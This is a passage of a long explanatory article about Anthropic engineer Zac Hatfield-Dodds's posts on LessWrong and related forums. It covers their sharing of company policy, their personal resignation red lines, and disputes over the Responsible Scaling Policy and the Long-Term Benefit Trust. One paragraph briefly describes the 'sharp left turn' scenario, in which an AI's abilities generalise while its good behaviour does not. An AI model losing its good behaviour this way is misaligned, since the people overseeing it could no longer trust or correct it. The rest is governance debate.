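# Zac Hatfield-Dodds as a public Anthropic voice in online AI safety communities

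## Who is Zac Hatfield-Dodds, and what do they do on the forums?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds is a software engineer and member of technical staff at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Python programmers know them for tools that find bugs. On online forums where people argue about the risks of AI, Hatfield-Dodds posts Anthropic's announcements, corrects mistakes about its policies and answers some of its critics, under a profile marked "views my own".

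Hatfield-Dodds still listed their Anthropic job in September 2026 on their profile at LessWrong, the forum they use most. Software Engineering Radio's *Zac Hatfield-Dodds on Property-Based Testing in Python* (2023) introduced them as the leader of Anthropic's assurance team, but the biography Hatfield-Dodds supplied for a 2025 Python conference gives only their general title.

Hatfield-Dodds came to AI from scientific computing and software testing. According to pretalx's *Zac Hatfield-Dodds*, a 2019 conference biography, they first used Python to analyse large environmental datasets, and were by then a researcher at the Australian National University's 3A Institute, which studied how to manage AI and other new technologies. They are the lead developer of Hypothesis, a tool for property-based testing. A programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, such as that sorting a list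 never changes its length, and Hypothesis generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. They also co-maintain Pytest, a widely used testing framework, and are a fellow of the Python Software Foundation.

Their doctoral research, also at the Australian National University, was on software testing and verification. In 2021, PyCon's *Zac Hatfield-Dodds* described them as dividing their time between the PhD, open-source projects and HypoFuzz, a testing business they had started. A year later, PyCon introduced them as an Anthropic employee. They joined Anthropic halfway through the PhD, which their LessWrong profile lists as ongoing. In the essay *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, they wrote that they would have finished the degree before moving to San Francisco if they had not been worried about extinction, and that they were sad to close the business.

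### The forums and the company's commitments

LessWrong is a public forum, started by the rationality community, where much debate about AI risk takes place. Its sister site, the Alignment Forum, carries more technical discussions of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The EA Forum is the main forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Hatfield-Dodds was already commenting on LessWrong before they did so as someone from Anthropic. Early in the Covid vaccine rollout, they wrote comments there defending Australia's approach to outbreaks.

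Readers on both forums can vote separately on how much they value a comment (karma) and whether they agree with it, so they can show that they value a comment they disagree with. A user's karma is a running total of the votes on what they have written. LessWrong shows agreement as a sum of weighted votes, so a score near zero may reflect either indifference or an even split. Hatfield-Dodds has asked LessWrong to copy the EA Forum, which shows how many people agree and how many disagree.

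Much of what they discuss there concerns two Anthropic commitments. One is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. The original version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level and a pause in training if the safeguards fell behind. Anthropic has revised it many times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, relies heavily on published risk reports.

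The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds special shares that entitle its trustees to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. This is meant to let people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors, though critics dispute how much power it gives the trustees in practice. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the RSP, the trust and the board must both approve when Anthropic proceeds partly on the ground that its model adds little to existing risk.

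### Relaying company material

Hatfield-Dodds's most visible activity on the forums is sharing Anthropic's own texts for discussion through link posts, which reproduce or summarise something published elsewhere. In March 2023 they posted a summary of "Core Views on AI Safety", in which Anthropic predicted that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, admitted that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and argued for experimental research on large models. Hatfield-Dodds added at the end that they were "really excited that we're sharing more of our thinking publicly".

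A reader asked why "Core Views" left out the company's policy work. Jack Clark, who led the policy team, wrote the answer, but he was ill that day, so Hatfield-Dodds posted it for him under a note that "Everything below is his words." Clark listed three kinds of work: briefing policymakers on how AI systems improve with scale, pressing for better safety measurements through the US standards agency NIST, and answering officials who got in touch. Hatfield-Dodds added one comment to the text, in brackets and under their own name. Where Clark had written that existing safety measurements "aren't very good", they explained that he meant the measurements should be improved. Without that comment, a careless reader could have taken the sentence as a reason to ignore measurement.

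In September 2023 they posted *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which combined two company announcements. It opens with "I'm delighted that Anthropic has formally committed to our responsible scaling policy." Readers have to notice that "I" means Hatfield-Dodds personally while "our" means Anthropic. Later that autumn they shared *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic paper on breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. They also shared the remarks on the responsible scaling policy that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit.

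The next big revision of the RSP came on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described "a more flexible and nuanced approach" to risk, and Hatfield-Dodds posted the announcement to LessWrong the same day under the title *Anthropic’s updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. The top comment, a long critique, objected to the flexibility, arguing that the first policy had at least aimed at thresholds tied to particular test results, while the new one left more to the judgment of executives. A second reader compared the old and new texts and found that parts of this complaint were wrong, and the critic withdrew those parts and kept the rest. Readers can't have that kind of exchange on a company blog, which is a fair argument for the link posts even if one discounts everything Hatfield-Dodds adds to them.

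By January 2026 the framing had become more guarded. On the 21st Hatfield-Dodds and a colleague, Drake Thomas, shared Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave and which it uses to train them. In a note at the top, they said that they worked at Anthropic but were "just sharing the linkpost" and had not been heavily involved in the writing. Hatfield-Dodds has also relayed policy outside the forums, in a talk about the RSP that is available as a podcast from Foresight Institute's *Zac Hatfield-Dodds*.

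### Correcting claims about Anthropic

When commenting on other people's posts, Hatfield-Dodds mostly supplies references. One writer, citing the Anthropic researcher Adam Jermyn, reported that the RSP required dangerous-capability tests every three months or after a fourfold increase in computing power. Hatfield-Dodds replied that nobody needed to take anyone's word for it, because "the RSP is public, and the relevant protocol is on page 12", and pasted in the passage. Jermyn was right. The first RSP required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The writer agreed that checking the document would have been worth the effort.

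In another reply, Hatfield-Dodds challenged someone who had cited two sources, including an article by Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, to support the claim that AI developers publicly treat superintelligence as a matter of when, not if. Hatfield-Dodds quoted the byline to show that Balwit wrote the article in a personal capacity, and added that both sources were full of phrases such as "possibility" and "could arrive". Hatfield-Dodds has also corrected an error that flattered them. In December 2024, a fundraising email for Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, listed them among people who had made "unusually large personal donations". They wrote publicly that they had given $1,000, much less than they usually give each year to the charity evaluator GiveWell.

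Some of Hatfield-Dodds's corrections involve interpretation. When a reader suggested that a footnote in the 2024 RSP left room for training a "potentially existentially catastrophic" system, Hatfield-Dodds answered that this "would clearly violate our RSP", because Anthropic would first have to publish safeguards for the next safety level and run tests to confirm that it did not need them yet, and because the footnote concerned much less dangerous models. Readers cannot check an employee's interpretation of a policy the way they can check a page number. The interpretation can also become outdated, since Anthropic can rewrite the policy and has done so.

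On the day of the 2024 update, Hatfield-Dodds also compared a set of transparency proposals by two outside writers with what Anthropic was already doing. They said the company did "most of these", and listed its published system prompts, reports on model capabilities and internal procedure for reporting violations of the RSP. They added that they personally supported regulation to make such steps binding on every developer. When a reader wanted strong outside audits, Hatfield-Dodds replied that they knew of no third party able to carry one out, and called the idea "a fabricated option". The list of existing practices is a correction, while the remark about audits defends the company on a question where informed people differ, but both came from the same account in the same friendly tone.

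### Arguing as an individual

Hatfield-Dodds also writes a good deal that is only partly about Anthropic, or not about it at all. The longest piece is *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, which they published on LessWrong on 14 January 2023 after conversations at conference parties. They wrote it as their own view, not their employer's, in response to the despair then common among people worried about AI. They found that training models to be helpful, harmless and honest was working better than they had expected, and so was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They doubted the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new situations while its good behaviour does not. The main evidence for it was an analogy with human evolution, but they pointed out that evolution had none of the foresight or supervision that researchers have.

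The argument that depends most on AI companies is that a careful developer can stop before a model becomes dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds reasoned that test results during training follow predictable trends, so the developer can watch for warning signs and halt in time. This shows that a developer could stop, but critics of the companies doubt that one would with competitors close behind. On that point the essay offers only the author's confidence that other labs would agree to a moratorium if one of them "saw something which really scared them". The essay's conclusion is more modest than its title. Hatfield-Dodds put the chance that AI disempowers all of humanity this century between 15 and 95 per cent, a range that rules out little except near-certain disaster.

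Hatfield-Dodds drew on their open-source work to criticise Meta for calling Llama 2, a language model it released in July 2023, open source. Writing "As an open-source maintainer and PSF Fellow", they objected that the licence shut out companies with more than 700 million users and forbade using the model to improve other models, and that either term breaks the accepted definition of open source. They argued that the second restriction also rules out useful safety work, such as having Llama 2 label the features that researchers find inside smaller models, while the risk of misuse stays as high as with a truly open release. They later added that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, agreed with them. They also cited sworn testimony by Meta's Yann LeCun about a release that "did not authorize commercial use", but this is weaker support, because Llama 2's licence does allow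 some commercial use and LeCun seems to have been describing the first Llama. Hatfield-Dodds works for a competitor of Meta, but their argument rests on the licence terms, which are public.

Hatfield-Dodds likes to bet on their opinions. In an early comment, they offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove how far the output of one small image classifier might shift in a narrowly defined case. They wanted to show how far mathematical proof was from guaranteeing the safety of advanced AI, and offered bets that nobody would produce the classifier proof by 2025, or anything similar for a model of GPT-3's class by 2040. One reader called this a strawman, arguing that safety researchers want theorems about general classes of agents, not particular datasets. Hatfield-Dodds apologised for being unclear, explained that they had not meant to dismiss every use of theorem-proving, and restated the disagreement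 more narrowly, saying that proofs about simplified models cannot give reliable guarantees about large ones. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, thought the remaining difference was one of degree. Hatfield-Dodds also won a bet against a user called MadHatter. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky confirmed the result, and Hatfield-Dodds asked for the winnings to go to GiveWell.

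Others have also disputed Hatfield-Dodds's factual claims. In a discussion of what safety-minded staff can achieve inside a reckless AI company, Hatfield-Dodds guessed that only one or two safety researchers had left a leading lab in protest at its safety policies. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, replied that many more than two had left because they thought their employers were reckless, and another reader counted around six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Hatfield-Dodds kept to the narrower claim that people mostly leave because they expect to be more effective elsewhere, in some cases partly because they no longer trust the lab.

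### Compared with colleagues

Karma totals don't support the conclusion that Hatfield-Dodds is the most active Anthropic employee on these forums. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, has the largest known total, with 14,791 karma on LessWrong. Thomas, who works on pretraining, has 1,756. Hubinger previously worked at OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so some of that total probably predates Anthropic. Karma is also a poor measure of activity, since one popular link post can earn more than dozens of useful replies. The constitution post alone drew 176 points, a tenth of Thomas's total.

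Among these colleagues, Hubinger mostly posts research, along with arguments for the RSP. Thomas has shared Anthropic papers and the constitution, so by 2025 Hatfield-Dodds was not the only one relaying company material. Holden Karnofsky wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long personal account of the February 2026 revision that goes well beyond anything Hatfield-Dodds has written to introduce a version of the policy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversaw the RSP's first year, can speak about the company from a more senior position. "Among the most active" fairly describes Hatfield-Dodds if it refers to the length and variety of their record on LessWrong, but ranking them by activity would require a count of comments, because karma doesn't measure how often someone posts.

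Hatfield-Dodds's documented activity is mostly on LessWrong. On the EA Forum, Hatfield-Dodds has left only a handful of short comments, most of them advice to hackathon participants on contributing to open-source software. Hubinger, who has 1,761 karma there, was the one who defended the RSP on that forum against critics who wanted a pause in AI development. The October 2024 RSP update reached the EA Forum through an outsider, when Stein-Perlman (2024) reposted the announcement in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* with a link to the LessWrong version. There is no X activity to compare, because Hatfield-Dodds reports having no social media accounts and invites people to send an email instead.

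## What limits do they set on speaking for Anthropic?

Hatfield-Dodds comments on LessWrong as an individual who works at Anthropic. Their profile there gives their job as "Technical staff at Anthropic (views my own)". An older version of the profile had no such disclaimer, and in the early years they sometimes put one in the comment itself. In the dispute over theorem-proving, for example, they mentioned joining the company and added "opinions my own, etc".

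Other early comments had no disclaimer. In one, Hatfield-Dodds responded to a summary of Anthropic's approach that they thought missed the point by writing their own in the first person plural, saying that "we" would get as much practice as possible at building safe AI "without making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". They also wrote that Anthropic was hiring. Anyone could have taken the comment for an official statement, and a disclaimer on a profile page would have done little to prevent that, because people seldom check a commenter's profile.

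Hatfield-Dodds applies the same distinction to colleagues. They objected to using Avital Balwit's personal essay as evidence of what AI developers say in public, because they did not think it "an appropriate citation for the claim". The objection is fair to Balwit, who had taken care not to speak for her employer. Her essay still has some value as evidence, since the beliefs of people close to the chief executive may affect what the company does.

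### Confidentiality

Hatfield-Dodds uses a disclaimer to clarify whose opinion a comment represents, but confidentiality also limits what they can say. They have written that confidentiality makes public writing "far more effortful than you might expect", and added that they had written and deleted much more without finding a concrete description worth posting.

Declining to comment protects a secret only if the refusals are consistent. If an employee denied false rumours and declined to comment on true ones, readers would soon work out that "no comment" meant "yes". An employee can avoid this by also declining when the true answer is dull, or even flattering. Intelligence agencies do the same when they neither confirm nor deny that a document exists.

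Consistent silence works because it makes a damaging secret and a harmless one look the same to readers. As a result, they cannot learn whether the company is hiding anything bad, whether the employee agrees with the company, or whether any colleagues have objected. They also have no good reason to count the silence against the company.

Some readers question how much of this secrecy Anthropic needs. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, accepted that someone bound by reasonable confidentiality agreements will find public argument difficult. But he hypothesized that many of the restrictions are unwarranted and serve to obscure what the company is doing. If so, Anthropic is responsible for much of its employees' difficulty in defending it. Outsiders can't easily test this, because they would have to know what the restrictions cover.

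Hatfield-Dodds has also used private knowledge to support an argument. In 2025 a long essay on LessWrong accused Anthropic's founders of speeding up AI development and giving poor safety reasons for it. Hatfield-Dodds replied that they strongly disagreed with the essay and that many of its factual claims were wrong, but that they lacked the time or energy for a detailed answer. They wanted to record "the bare fact" that they had detailed views on these issues, based partly on "a lot of non-public information". This disclosed no secrets, but it did hint that someone who had seen the inside evidence still supported the company. Readers cannot check that evidence, so the weight they give the reply depends on whether they trust Hatfield-Dodds.

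### The red lines

In the same reply, Hatfield-Dodds made a promise that did not depend on disclosing anything. They said they had joined Anthropic in 2021 because they thought it "an extraordinarily good way to help make AI go well for humanity", and still thought so. They would quit if they changed their mind or if the company crossed any of the lines they had written down. A reader asked what the lines were.

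Hatfield-Dodds explained that these were personal commitments. They had written some down before joining and others when a topic came up later, as the RSP and the LTBT did. Some are "hard", meaning that a particular event would trigger them, and others are "soft" and depend on Hatfield-Dodds's best judgment. They had also committed not to count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to avoid leaving or speaking out. They were "not comfortable giving a full or exact list", but gave four examples of what would make them quit:

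- coming to believe that Anthropic was, on net, bad for the world
- the end of the LTBT, unless something good took its place
- "Severe or willful violation of our RSP, or misleading the public about it"
- no longer trusting the company's leaders to act with integrity.

The end of the LTBT is the easiest of these for an outsider to check. Only Hatfield-Dodds can judge the first and last, and the RSP line is only partly checkable because someone has to decide what counts as severe. Because the full list is private, readers can't tell whether Anthropic has crossed a line that Hatfield-Dodds did not mention, or whether Hatfield-Dodds has changed one. Even so, the promise is more specific than most employees' assurances about their employer. Because it is public, Hatfield-Dodds has to expect questions about it whenever Anthropic does something controversial.

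One critic asked what would happen if the Long-Term Benefit Trust continued to exist but provided no meaningful oversight. The critic thought this was already true because Anthropic's leaders had strong control over appointments to the board. Hatfield-Dodds called this "simply false". He said the leaders might influence the trustees, but the trust formally controlled the board, and nobody could take that control away without the trust's approval or some extremely difficult amendments. Anthropic also consulted the trustees on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy and sent them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. Hatfield-Dodds described the trust as "a backstop" rather than a group that manages the company day to day, and said he had seen no problems with how it worked.

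The critic agreed about the legal power but worried about power in practice, because the trustees had been slow to appoint directors, had chosen nobody from outside with expertise in AI safety, and did not do the job full time. The critic suggested that the trust hire its own staff, and that a safety researcher whom Anthropic could not fire report to it directly. Hatfield-Dodds replied that it was fine to take a few months to find the right person. They had spent about a decade on nonprofit boards and the committees that appoint them, and found it frustrating that almost nobody in these discussions seemed to understand how such structures normally work. The critic objected that boards normally do much less than their stated purpose suggests, and thought that this would be "dramatically insufficient" for a company trying to build AI that could transform the world.

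Hatfield-Dodds had the stronger argument about what the trust is entitled to do, but the critic had found a gap in the red line. As Hatfield-Dodds worded it, the line concerns the trust's abolition, so a trust that kept all its rights but never used them would not cross it. Hatfield-Dodds would have to notice that failure under one of the softer lines.

### Did version 3 of the RSP cross a line?

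The line about the RSP faced a harder test on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic adopted version 3 of the policy. The company dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, and kept a narrower one that applies when it is in the lead. The policy also allows Anthropic to proceed on the "marginal-risk" argument that its model adds little to existing risk.

A critic returned to the list of red lines and asked why version 3 of the RSP was not a wilful violation. Anthropic had followed its own procedure for changing the policy, but the critic doubted that Hatfield-Dodds could think the procedure mattered much if the company was always going to change the RSP once it became too burdensome. If version 3 did not violate the RSP even in spirit, the critic could not see what would, short of Hatfield-Dodds deciding that Anthropic was bad for the world. That was already a separate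 red line, so the RSP line would be redundant. The critic asked for an example of a real violation that did not simply amount to the leaders being untrustworthy or having bad judgment.

Hatfield-Dodds answered that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". He gave five examples of what would count as a serious or wilful violation by Anthropic: proceeding on a marginal-risk justification without approval from the board and the LTBT, breaking the commitments on pausing and safety measures that apply when it is in the lead, knowingly putting misleading content in a risk report, removing too much from the reports it gives to external reviewers, and retaliating against an employee who reported non-compliance with the policy.

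These examples answer the critic's request because each is a specific act that Anthropic could commit while Hatfield-Dodds still thought the company was good for the world overall. Most would be hard to see from outside. The public doesn't watch the board vote or read the unredacted reports, so this line is most useful if Hatfield-Dodds, or a colleague who would tell them, is in a position to notice. All five are breaches of the policy as it stands after the update. Anthropic can't violate a commitment it has already removed by the proper procedure, so the RSP line covers only the rules in force at the time and doesn't stop Anthropic from weakening them.

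Hatfield-Dodds agreed that a bad update "might well trigger" the line about Anthropic being bad for the world or the one about the integrity of its leaders, but wrote that this update did not. They thought version 3 was a better response to the situation than earlier versions. They said they objected to version 2 because following it "would not actually lead to good outcomes", not because of its cost. In a footnote, they wrote that governments had mostly fallen short of their hopes from 2023 and 2024 for action on catastrophic risks, and that several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments.

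The reasoning seems to be that a pause by one careful company does little good if less careful ones carry on. This is a serious argument, but it is much less hopeful than Hatfield-Dodds's January 2023 essay, in which they expected other labs to join a moratorium if one of them saw something frightening enough. It also doesn't answer the critics' complaint. A commitment to pause unilaterally is most valuable when competitors are not pausing, since that is when a company is most tempted to continue. If Anthropic drops the commitment because its competitors won't match it, people who relied on it will reasonably ask what it was for.

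Another commenter objected along those lines to the second half of the red line, about misleading the public. The commenter guessed that most people had taken the RSP, or at least its rule against releasing dangerous systems, as a promise that "we won't do this", rather than a promise that Anthropic would not do it unless it publicly changed its mind first. The commenter admitted that good data on this would be hard to get, but said that there had been substantial confusion even within the AI safety community and that Anthropic could easily have cleared most of it up. To the commenter, letting a large part of the public go on misunderstanding seemed to count as misleading it.

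The commenter then set out three choices for Hatfield-Dodds, who could agree that Anthropic had met the condition for quitting, argue that the public had always known the promise was open to revision, or, if the RSP really had been a firm promise, deny that it implied a further promise to keep it permanently. The commenter asked where Hatfield-Dodds disagreed. The thread contains no later answer from them. Hatfield-Dodds had already said that they would read concrete suggestions for improving the RSP and argue internally for any they agreed with, but that they were unlikely to find public engagement a good use of their time and energy.

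This was the stronger of the two challenges, because the difference between updating a policy and violating it does not answer it. A company can follow a document exactly and still mislead people about how much the document binds it. One possible defence is that Anthropic had set out in advance a process for changing the policy, so a careful reader had fair warning. Calling someone misleading also usually implies that they knew about the false impression, so much would depend on what the leaders knew. The critic who had asked about the LTBT had earlier claimed that Anthropic let a well-known and convenient misconception about the RSP go uncorrected, misleading employees as well as the public, but did not say what the misconception was. The same critic had asked whether "severe or willful" was meant to apply to misleading the public as well as to violating the policy. Hatfield-Dodds responded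 to the critic's points about the trust but not to that question.

### How much does a threat to resign convey?

Hatfield-Dodds did not resign over version 3, and readers have to decide how much that tells them. An argument Hatfield-Dodds made in early 2025, before they had described any of the red lines, is relevant because they guessed that only one or two safety researchers had left a leading lab in protest at its safety policies, and that even those few had not seen staying as viable.

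Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was the reader who counted around six. Habryka conceded that it was hard to say people had quit "to protest safety policies", but thought they had certainly used their departures to protest. Habryka named five former OpenAI employees, most of whom had left with "a pretty big public message". Hatfield-Dodds replied that two of the five, Miles Brundage and Richard Ngo, had not given safety policies among their reasons (*All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, an archive on the Alignment Forum). Habryka read Ngo's message very differently. Habryka agreed about Brundage's resignation statement but pointed to later harsh criticism of OpenAI on Brundage's blog.

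A former OpenAI employee then said that distrust of OpenAI's leadership had been a significant factor in their decision to leave, but bad safety policies had not. The person whose question had started the argument said they had meant "safety policies" more broadly, and that they and Hatfield-Dodds had perhaps talked past each other. Hatfield-Dodds's low figure is easier to defend if the term is defined narrowly. Habryka's count is more useful to anyone who wants to know whether departures are a warning, since people who leave because they no longer trust the leadership are giving one, whatever they think of the written policy. Hatfield-Dodds's own red lines cover both reasons for leaving.

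People who leave often make no public statement. Another participant, who had talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought their employers were not cautious enough, said that most had not directly criticised the companies afterwards. They had found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily tell such a resignation from an ordinary change of job, so Hatfield-Dodds's readiness to speak out matters at least as much as their readiness to leave. Hatfield-Dodds noted at the time that, in the 2024 RSP, Anthropic committed not to use non-disparagement agreements, in which people promise not to criticise a company, if they could discourage anyone from raising safety concerns publicly. A former employee could therefore criticise Anthropic, though confidentiality might still prevent them from giving the evidence.

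Even a public resignation can be hard to interpret. In September 2026 the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon quit and wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. According to Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, although they agreed that the danger was real. People in their position disagree about whether working at Anthropic reduces the danger, and Hatfield-Dodds's first red line depends on the same judgment.

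## Do staff comments stand in for official accountability?

Hatfield-Dodds can describe how Anthropic treats its commitments but cannot bind the company. Some critics think this is too convenient for Anthropic. In their account, when the company publishes a commitment and outsiders ask how firm it is, many of the answers come from employees who speak only for themselves. People trust those answers and may choose a job or support a law because of them. When Anthropic then changes the policy, nobody has broken a promise, because the employees had no authority to make one and the company never promised quite what people remember.

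The complaint is fair only if employees made the commitments sound firmer than the official texts did, or if their comments replaced statements Anthropic would otherwise have made.

Critics have mostly made the argument piecemeal. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman published a list of requests to Anthropic on LessWrong, and Hatfield-Dodds replied that employees found public discussion exhausting. One commenter sympathised, but thought the company itself owed the public a clearer account of what it would do if a model's test results looked dangerous. That commenter had criticised Anthropic many times and been told that its conduct would look better to someone who knew what went on "behind the scenes". A second commenter shared the worry and asked for Hatfield-Dodds's view of Anthropic's official communications. This commenter held the communications and policy teams to a higher standard than other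 employees, because the company pays them to do that work.

Ben Pace blamed Anthropic's leaders, who in his view almost never answered critics "unless there's a potential major embarrassment". He praised Hatfield-Dodds for taking part at all. Hatfield-Dodds's comments prompted the argument, but the critics mainly faulted the company.

### The trust on paper and in practice

The 2025 dispute about the LTBT is a useful test because much of what Hatfield-Dodds wrote can now be checked against documents. The critic was apparently Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Hatfield-Dodds had pointed to the trust's consultation on the RSP and the reports it receives before releases, and thought it "pretty reasonable to call this meaningful oversight".

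The October 2024 RSP already provided for both the consultation and the reports, but a reader thanked Hatfield-Dodds for the "clarifying" details, so the comment was useful as a guide to a public document. The trust's power over the board had been public since at least 2023, when the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three.

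Hatfield-Dodds told readers to look in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation for the "extremely difficult amendments" that could override the trust, but declined to link to it because earlier commentators had misunderstood it. loops (2026) examined a later version in *Anthropic's corporate structure* and found that shareholders could not convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent, which supports Hatfield-Dodds. But the agreement that governs the trust is private, and loops presumed that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* similarly complains that stockholders can apparently overrule the trust on terms Anthropic has not published. Outsiders therefore can't assess the exception that Hatfield-Dodds put in a footnote.

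The critic cited a Time article as evidence that Anthropic was content for people to think the trust weak. According to the article, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, had assured investors that a crisis like the one at OpenAI, whose board had fired its chief executive, could not happen at Anthropic. Its author also described the trust's influence as limited. The critic thought this description was legally wrong, but suspected that Anthropic had sought the article out to calm shareholders. An impression of weakness could actually weaken the trust, since an institution's power depends partly on what people believe about it.

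Hatfield-Dodds agreed that the article was "materially wrong about a bunch of stuff". The article suggested that directors chosen by the trust would face much the same incentives as other directors. Hatfield-Dodds replied that all directors have the same duties, and that the trust's appointees would probably own a very different amount of stock from the chief executive. The critic then asked, in effect, why Anthropic had left a convenient error uncorrected, but Hatfield-Dodds had already said they were done with the thread.

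This is the critics' best example. Investors who read Time had no reason to look for a correction in a LessWrong comment, and the commenter could not issue a correction on the company's behalf.

A former management consultant gave some support to Hatfield-Dodds's account of how boards normally work, pointing out that a board can keep a list of emergency appointees and still leave a seat empty while a better candidate sells shares in a competitor. An empty seat is therefore weak evidence of neglect. The consultant's point does not answer the critic's objection that normal practice was not enough here. The critic wanted to hear from governance experts with no stake in Anthropic on that question.

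### What the 2026 filing changed

When Anthropic registered its shares for sale to the public in October 2026, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirmed that the trust could elect and remove directors who "together will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board. That majority is counted over all authorized seats, including vacant ones. Earlier that month, loops had counted seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill, with one of those four vacant. The trust's choices therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. In 2025 Hatfield-Dodds had called the board "LTBT-controlled", which describes the trust's legal rights better than it describes the board with that seat vacant.

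The filing also supports Hatfield-Dodds's description of the trust as a backstop. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic denied in the filing that the trustees had authority over strategy or daily management. When former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic wrote that the trustees also advise the company on "critical decisions", particularly those involving AI's risks.

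Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that the founders' new share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, Hatfield-Dodds's footnote about difficult amendments matters more than it seemed to in 2025, because the people who could override the trust include the leaders it is meant to check.

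Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which was similar to the critic's complaint in 2025. By late October 2026 the trustees were Bernanke, a Harvard physicist, and the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, with one seat empty.

### Was the RSP a promise?

The broadest evidence about staff assurances concerns the RSP, and most of it involves people other than Hatfield-Dodds. When Anthropic adopted version 3, Holden Karnofsky accepted that it had been easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast" and committing to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Oliver Habryka replied that employees had told him so directly more than a dozen times. When he pressed them about what he saw as an earlier broken promise not to advance AI capabilities, they disputed that promise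 but said the RSP was an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to.

Habryka's one public example was an exchange from 2023. A critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger dismissively replied that the conditions "are very clear" and quoted the policy's commitment to pause. In 2026, Hubinger said that he had been describing the text, that its conditions were clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change them was a separate question. He added that he had always said RSPs depended on leading to regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely.

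Habryka thought this missed the word "actually". In his view, the most important condition was whether Anthropic's leaders would still want to pause when the time came, because if they didn't, they could rewrite the policy. He imagined telling a worried LessWrong user that the site's privacy policy clearly forbade sharing private messages, then changing the policy a week later and sharing them. Another participant, who had at first taken Hubinger's reply literally, agreed that someone who says "commit" should not mean "commit unless we change our mind".

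Hubinger was right about what the document contained, and Habryka was right about what a reader would take from the exchange. But the pause commitment came from Anthropic, not its employees. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the link post that Hatfield-Dodds shared in 2023, includes the company's own statement that its safety levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic also withdrew the commitment in its own name. Some employees seem to have added confidence that it would last, although, as Habryka acknowledged, the RSP had always allowed for revision.

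One commenter said people had made career decisions because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky suspected there was some truth in such claims but was surprised to have seen so few specifics about who promised what to whom. He could not recall encountering such promises firsthand, and said he would never have agreed that only the details of the RSP would change.

Habryka gave one specific example, in which employees had told him that Anthropic aimed to protect its models from state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not. He thought that level of security was unachievable, and many of them told him to defer to the company's security experts. He said this led some people outside the company to wrongly assume that China would be unable to steal the most powerful American models, and to plan accordingly. Someone who had discussed the subject with funders and policy researchers replied that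 they had never heard any of them mention Anthropic's RSP. Both were recalling private conversations, so outsiders can't settle the matter, but Karnofsky's admission about the general impression makes Habryka's account more believable.

Habryka mentioned Hatfield-Dodds only in a footnote, which noted that Hatfield-Dodds had marked Hubinger's 2023 comment with an "agree" reaction. The reaction may have meant only that Hubinger had read the policy correctly, and it was not an assurance. Habryka did not say that Hatfield-Dodds was one of the employees who had spoken to him privately. Hatfield-Dodds's phrase in the 2023 link post, "formally committed", was strong but matched the company's language.

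### Private assurances about the frontier

The earlier promise Habryka had in mind was less well documented. Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. The writer Gwern spoke at length with Dario Amodei in October 2022, before the RSP existed, and came away with a similar impression. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for competitors to move first. Gwern thought the releases of the first two Claude models fit this policy.

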